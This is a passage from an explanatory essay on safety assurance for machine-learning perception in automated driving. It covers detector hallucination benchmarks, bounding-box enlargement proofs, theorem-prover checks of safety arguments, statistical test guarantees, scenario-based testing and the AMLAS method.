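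For a car in traffic this is much harder. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe given the positions of other road users, but those positions come from a learned perception system. If that system has missed a pedestrian, the manoeuvre passes the check. A conventional emergency brake avoids this dependence, but its response is crude and it deals mainly with collisions ahead, whereas one American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose several layers, in which different AI systems prevent most dangerous situations and a conventionally assured backup rarely has to act. They admit it is difficult to build a backup that covers every hazard without too many false alarms.

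They also warn against multiplying failure rates. If a network and its checker each fail once in 10,000 cases, they fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent, which cannot feasibly be confirmed. The warning applies especially to monitors that read neuron values, because these share the network's early layers and any mistakes those layers make, as with the snow-covered bend. Engineers can use conventional methods to assure the code that compares activation patterns, but this shows only that the comparison is correct. Whether the patterns separate safe inputs from unsafe ones depends on the network and the data.

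Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is safer wherever a conventional guard works. But such a guard can't handle most of what a car's cameras have to recognise, so developers need something like Cheng's requirements there. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception needs both approaches.

Cheng's work on generative AI combines the two kinds of checker. In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) require each demographic group to appear at least once within a set number of images on a given theme, such as successful business leaders. A counter for each group drops by one with each relevant image and resets when the group appears. If there are four groups, the limit is 50 and the first 47 images all show the same group, the other three counters stand at 3. That leaves just enough images to show each missing group once, so the program adds an instruction to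 the user's next prompt to show one of them. This prevents long absences but does not ensure equal shares, since one group can still make up 94% of the images.

In tests of image generators from OpenAI and Zhipu AI, the gender results would have met a limit of about 5 images for business leaders but 13 to 20 for poor people. The counters are ordinary code, and Cheng and colleagues can argue that they are correct much as engineers do for real-time schedulers. But they assume that other AI models correctly identify which prompts are relevant and which group each image shows, and that the generator follows the added instruction.

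### Measuring detectors on objects they were not trained on

An object detector can mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one, for example by labelling a camel as a pedestrian. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Cheng co-wrote, calls this a hallucination and notes that a false pedestrian could trigger emergency braking. Developers usually add a filter that relabels suspicious objects as unknown. Researchers compare filters by setting each one to keep 95% of familiar objects and measuring the share of hallucinations it lets through.

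Cheng and colleagues found that a widely used test set gave misleading results. None of its 1,852 images should contain a familiar object, but 104 do. These images contain 220 familiar objects, about 13% of everything the detectors reported in the set. When a detector correctly reported a car in one of these images, the test counted the report as a hallucination. This raised the measured error by 5.6 percentage points for detectors trained on BDD-100K, a collection of driving images, and by 9.9 for those trained on PASCAL VOC, a general collection.

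The images of familiar objects had the opposite fault, because about 17% of those from BDD-100K and 9% of those from PASCAL VOC also contain something unfamiliar. A filter that correctly rejects an unfamiliar object in these images is marked wrong, which tends to make the threshold more lenient. Cheng and his colleagues estimated these percentages with another learned detector, so the figures include that detector's mistakes.

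For their own experiments, they built two new sets of about 1,000 images each and inspected them by hand. The "near" set contains objects similar to the familiar classes, and the "far" set contains less similar objects or plain backgrounds. They then changed the detector itself, in addition to adding a filter. They asked a language model to suggest categories that resemble the familiar ones, checked the suggestions, and collected about 2,000 images. They trained the detector for 20 more rounds to treat the objects in these images as background. The table gives the number of hallucinated objects before and after.

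| Training data | Test set | Original detector | With filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K | Near | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD-100K | Far | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
| PASCAL VOC | Near | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
| PASCAL VOC | Far | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

On the driving data, retraining and the filter together removed 88% of hallucinations, and retraining alone removed more than the filter alone. The filter is weakest on the cases that remain after retraining. At the usual setting on BDD-100K, the best filter let through 60% of the near hallucinations and 70% of the far ones, while a filter based on box abstractions let through 69% and 79%. At that setting, a filter also relabels one familiar object in twenty as unknown. The car would therefore have to treat unknown objects as obstacles, because if it ignored them, it would ignore some real pedestrians.

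Retraining lowered mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detectors, by about one percentage point. An extended journal version, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026), examines this trade-off more closely. The original driving detector scored 26.3% and produced 1,344 hallucinations. When He and colleagues retrained it on the categories whose names were closest in meaning to the familiar ones, hallucinations fell to 203 and the score fell to 24.6%, a relative loss of more than 6%. Retraining on the most distant categories left 334 hallucinations and a score of 25.2%.

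Some errors survived both the retraining and the filter. The detector trained on PASCAL VOC labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird, an offshore drilling platform as a boat and a sculpture of a clothed bear as a person. Cheng and colleagues attribute these errors to close resemblance, misleading backgrounds and similar outlines, and they do not expect filtering or retraining alone to eliminate them.

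## From test results to a safety argument

A safety case has to get from test results, such as counts of a detector's hallucinations, to a conclusion about the people in front of the car. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) work through this step for one small example, a network that draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images. They check their reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated premises.

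### Why a higher overlap score can be less safe

Developers usually score a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Boxes that do not overlap score 0, and a perfect match scores 1.

Suppose one predicted box covers exactly the left four-fifths of a pedestrian, which gives it an IoU of 0.8. Another box contains the whole pedestrian but is twice as wide and 1.2 times as tall, so its IoU is only 1/2.4, or 0.42. If the car's motion planner treats everything outside a box as free road and keeps no extra distance, the car could hit the uncovered fifth in the first case, but it cannot hit the pedestrian in the second. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole label, the box that a human annotator drew.

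This definition leads to a remedy that needs no retraining. Engineers run the network on its training images and measure how far they would have to stretch each predicted box to cover its label. In the paper's illustration, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide, and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as tall. A small program after the network then stretches every box by the largest ratios, 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height. The program can't help when the network misses a pedestrian altogether, because there is no box to stretch.

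Enlarging every box to 2.28 times its area, including those that were already right, makes the car unnecessarily cautious. It may brake for people standing safely beside its lane. The enlargement also reduces the IoU of a perfect prediction to 0.44. A single badly placed box in the training data can set the enlargement ratio for all the others.

*Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Cheng co-wrote, derives the ratio mathematically instead. If the IoU never falls below α, stretching each predicted box by a factor of (2 − α)/α is always enough to cover the object. In the worst case, the predicted box lies inside the correct one, flush with one side, and covers only a fraction α of its width. For α = 0.5 and an object 2 metres wide, the predicted box is 1 metre wide and must extend another metre on one side. Because it stretches equally in both directions,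 it must become 3 metres wide.

They compared this factor with the stretching that cars actually needed in images from a driving simulator:

| Lowest IoU (α) | Width factor proved sufficient | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 4.40 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

A factor of 3 would make a car 1.8 metres wide appear 5.4 metres wide, which is more than a motorway lane. But the average factor is also a poor guide. For α = 0.5, the largest measured factor is ten standard deviations above the average, so even adding six standard deviations to the average would have left part of a car uncovered in the training data.

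A planner that always keeps its own distance from objects can reduce the stretching needed, but only slightly for wide objects. Schuster and colleagues calculate that a buffer of 50 centimetres on each side lowers the factor from 3 to 2.87, because the program has to allow for the largest car seen at its widest, 7.43 metres along the diagonal.

They point out that the proved factor, unlike the measured one, does not depend on how well the training images represent the road. It still requires the IoU to stay above α on the road, and only data can support that assumption.

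### What the theorem prover exposed

Cheng and colleagues first drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram that links a safety goal to the claims and evidence supporting it. The goal, G1, was that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian anywhere in the operational domain. Two claims supported it:

- E1: The training data faithfully represent the operational domain.
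- E2: On the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label.

G1 does not follow, because it is a claim about pedestrians and E2 is only about their labels. If annotators habitually cut off people's feet, the enlarged boxes could cover every label in the training data and still leave the feet outside. E1 would then only carry the same fault over to the road.

When Cheng and colleagues translated the claims into logic for the theorem prover PVS, they could not complete the proof without two more:

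- E3: On the training data, the label always covers the actual pedestrian.
- E4: If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E2, E3 and E4 establish that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in every training image, and E1 extends this to the operational domain. E4 is trivial geometry, but E3 is a demanding requirement for the people who label the data, and somebody has to check that they meet it. A careful reader might have noticed the gap without a theorem prover, but would be much less likely to notice it in a safety case with hundreds of claims.

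The gap also affects attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case. Several researchers have proposed using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. The assessor states their confidence in each supporting claim, and the theory's rules combine these values into a confidence in the goal. An assessor with full confidence in E1 and E2 could conclude that G1 is certain, even though G1 does not follow without E3. If the assessor is only 90% sure of E3, the argument cannot support full confidence in G1. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated figure is only an upper bound.

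More precisely, the figure limits how much support this argument gives. G1 might still be true if E3 is false, because the stretching could happen to cover the missing feet. Ordinary probabilities would be just as misleading as Dempster-Shafer theory if the assessor left out a premise.

### A premise that is too strong

Premise E1 extends the argument from the training data to driving on the road. In its formal version, any behaviour that holds for every training image also holds for every image in the operational domain. A behaviour here is any relation between the predicted box, possibly after adjustment, and a second box computed from the image. The formal specification allows any rule for computing the second box.

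That freedom has the odd consequence that E1 can hold only if every image in the operational domain is already in the training set. The rule could assign one box, A, to every training image and a different box, B, to every other image. The statement "the rule assigns A to this image" is then true of every training image, so by E1 it must be true of every image in the operational domain. But the rule assigns A only to training images.

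No real driving system could satisfy this condition. The proof of G1 is valid, but this premise is false for any network that will process new images. Cheng and colleagues call the condition "extremely strong", say they chose it for ease of understanding, and leave relaxing it to later work.

Restricting E1 to the one behaviour that matters, the enlarged box covering the pedestrian, would reduce it to the claim that if this never fails in training, it never fails on the road. That is hardly more than G1 itself. A weaker claim about how often it fails is easier to defend. Suppose engineers measure how much the box must be enlarged for each of 10,000 pedestrians not used in training. If the next pedestrian comes from the same source, the chance that they need a larger width or height ratio than any of the 10,000 is at most about 0.02%.

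### Safety as a probability

By 2023, Bensalem and colleagues were arguing for this kind of claim. They describe a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers establish exactly where a system is safe and then operate it confidently inside that boundary. They think this works mainly for traditional systems with fairly simple, predictable behaviour. For complex AI systems, they favour a "probabilistic" view, in which the safety boundary is too blurred to draw precisely, so engineers should measure how likely the various outcomes are.

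They propose analysing the whole system as well as the learned component. The system analysis shows which errors matter, since misclassifying an object may not change what the car does. The component analysis supplies error rates. If perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the car, one error rate for the whole network is enough. If they are correlated, the system analysis needs an error bound for the particular input the network is processing.

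The result should be a statistical guarantee that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, about 3,000 failure-free tests are enough. A network that errs on one input in 1,000 would pass n independent tests without an error with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,700 tests.

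Estimating the rate takes far more data if engineers use Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Bensalem and colleagues suggest. It limits the gap between the measured and the true rate without any assumption about what the true rate is. The number of samples is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

which gives about 1.5 million samples for 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.001 above the measured one. Ruling out an error of that size in both directions takes about 1.8 million. The inequality has to allow for rates near 50%, where results vary most, so it is wasteful when errors are rare.

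Collecting even 3,000 independent tests is harder than it sounds. A camera taking ten images a second records 3,000 images in five minutes, but they are not independent tests because each image is nearly the same as the one before. The guarantee is also weak for driving, because at ten images a second, an error rate of 0.001 per image means one error every 100 seconds on average.

Bensalem and colleagues do not expect a network to achieve such a guarantee alone, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor uses a separate box abstraction for each cluster of similar neuron values. It accepts a new decision if the values fall in a box built from good decisions and rejects it if they fall in one built from bad decisions. One guarantee limits the error rate inside each box, and a second limits how often the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs in one of the confirmed boxes.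 Bensalem and colleagues leave to future work the formula that would combine the two into a guarantee for the whole component.

That formula will have to account for many uncertain guarantees. If a monitor has 100 boxes and each guarantee has 95% confidence, up to five will be false on average. Engineers who want 95% confidence in all 100 can require 99.95% for each. With ε = 0.001, this takes about 7,600 error-free samples per box, or 760,000 in total. They also need new samples, because a box drawn around good decisions will contain few errors from the data used to draw it.

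### When the road differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same mixture of conditions as the inputs on the road. Suppose a network errs on one clear image in 2,000 and one foggy image in 50. If 1% of the test images are foggy, its overall error rate is about 0.07%, below the guaranteed limit of 0.1%. In a winter month when 20% of images are foggy, the same network has an error rate of 0.44%, more than four times that limit.

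Burton (2022) agrees in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that assurance for learned systems needs statistical arguments, but he argues that engineers can never fully know the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation, and he wants other evidence to support it, such as tests of particular weaknesses and measurements of how many errors the runtime checks catch.

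This problem is worse when testers choose difficult situations. Car makers prefer such scenario-based testing to simply driving, because accidents are so rare that it could take millions or billions of miles to demonstrate safety that way. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that developers can't yet say when to stop scenario-based testing or how much risk remains afterwards. Covering every type of scenario answers neither question. To calculate the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario, testers must multiply the failure rate for each type by how often that type occurs on the road, and add up the results.

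Zhao and colleagues also question whether choosing difficult scenarios always makes a car safer. They compare two ways of finding and repairing a single fault, and their formulas are easy to try with numbers. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario and a budget of 1,000 tests. The fault affects 10% of the situations in one type and none in the others. Scenario-based testing gives every type ten tests, so it misses the fault with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Random driving samples each type as often as it occurs:

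- If the affected type makes up 0.1% of driving, 1,000 random scenarios miss the fault with a probability of about 90%. Scenario-based testing is clearly better.
- If it makes up 20% of driving, random scenarios are practically certain to find the fault. Scenario-based testing still misses it 35% of the time, and the car then fails in 2% of all scenarios.

Neither method is always better. The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress, because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average.

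Testers usually run difficult scenarios in a simulator, so they need to know whether its failure rate matches the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a check and illustrate it with invented figures. On the road, 17 of 500 scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%). In the simulator, 45 of 2,000 do (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, and these figures give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes, at 95.1%.

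They then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and obtain a rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. This narrow range applies to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulation cannot narrow that range without independent reason to trust the simulator.

A tolerance of two percentage points would also be useless for rare failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, 500 real scenarios would have a 61% chance of containing no failure, in which case a simulator that never produced a failure would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample can make the check unreliable in this way. They want to combine test results with prior evidence, such as evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models, and they present the method as a first step.

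### How to organise the evidence

Researchers at the University of York have developed a broader method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: the scope of the safety claim, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage, developers fill in a template in Goal Structuring Notation with their own claims, assumptions and evidence.

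In their worked example, a stop sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require each label to contain the entire sign, even if something partly hides it. This requirement is E3 applied to stop signs, and they arrive at it by asking whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, without using a theorem prover.

In the same example, the detector must find signs in 95% of images taken within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues translate these requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score combines missed signs, false reports and IoU, so a detector could reach it by doing well on one and badly on another. AMLAS requires developers to justify the translation, but relies on expert review or simulation for this. Writing the requirements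 as logical formulas, as Cheng and colleagues did for pedestrians, would show that the single score does not imply the three separate limits.

AMLAS covers much that E1 to E4 leave out. It requires verification data that the development team has not used, whereas the 2021 argument uses stretching ratios measured on the training set. It also requires developers to repeat the tests on the car's hardware, where a compressed version of the network may perform worse, and to plan how to monitor the network in use. AMLAS is therefore the better starting point for organising a complete safety case, and formal logic is most useful for checking individual steps within it.

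Neither method removes the need for a representative sample. AMLAS recommends verification data with an unusually large share of difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. Such data help find faults, but the error rate measured on them is not the error rate on the road. Developers who want a statistical guarantee need either to know how often each condition occurs in operation or to have a second test set collected in the proportions the car will meet.
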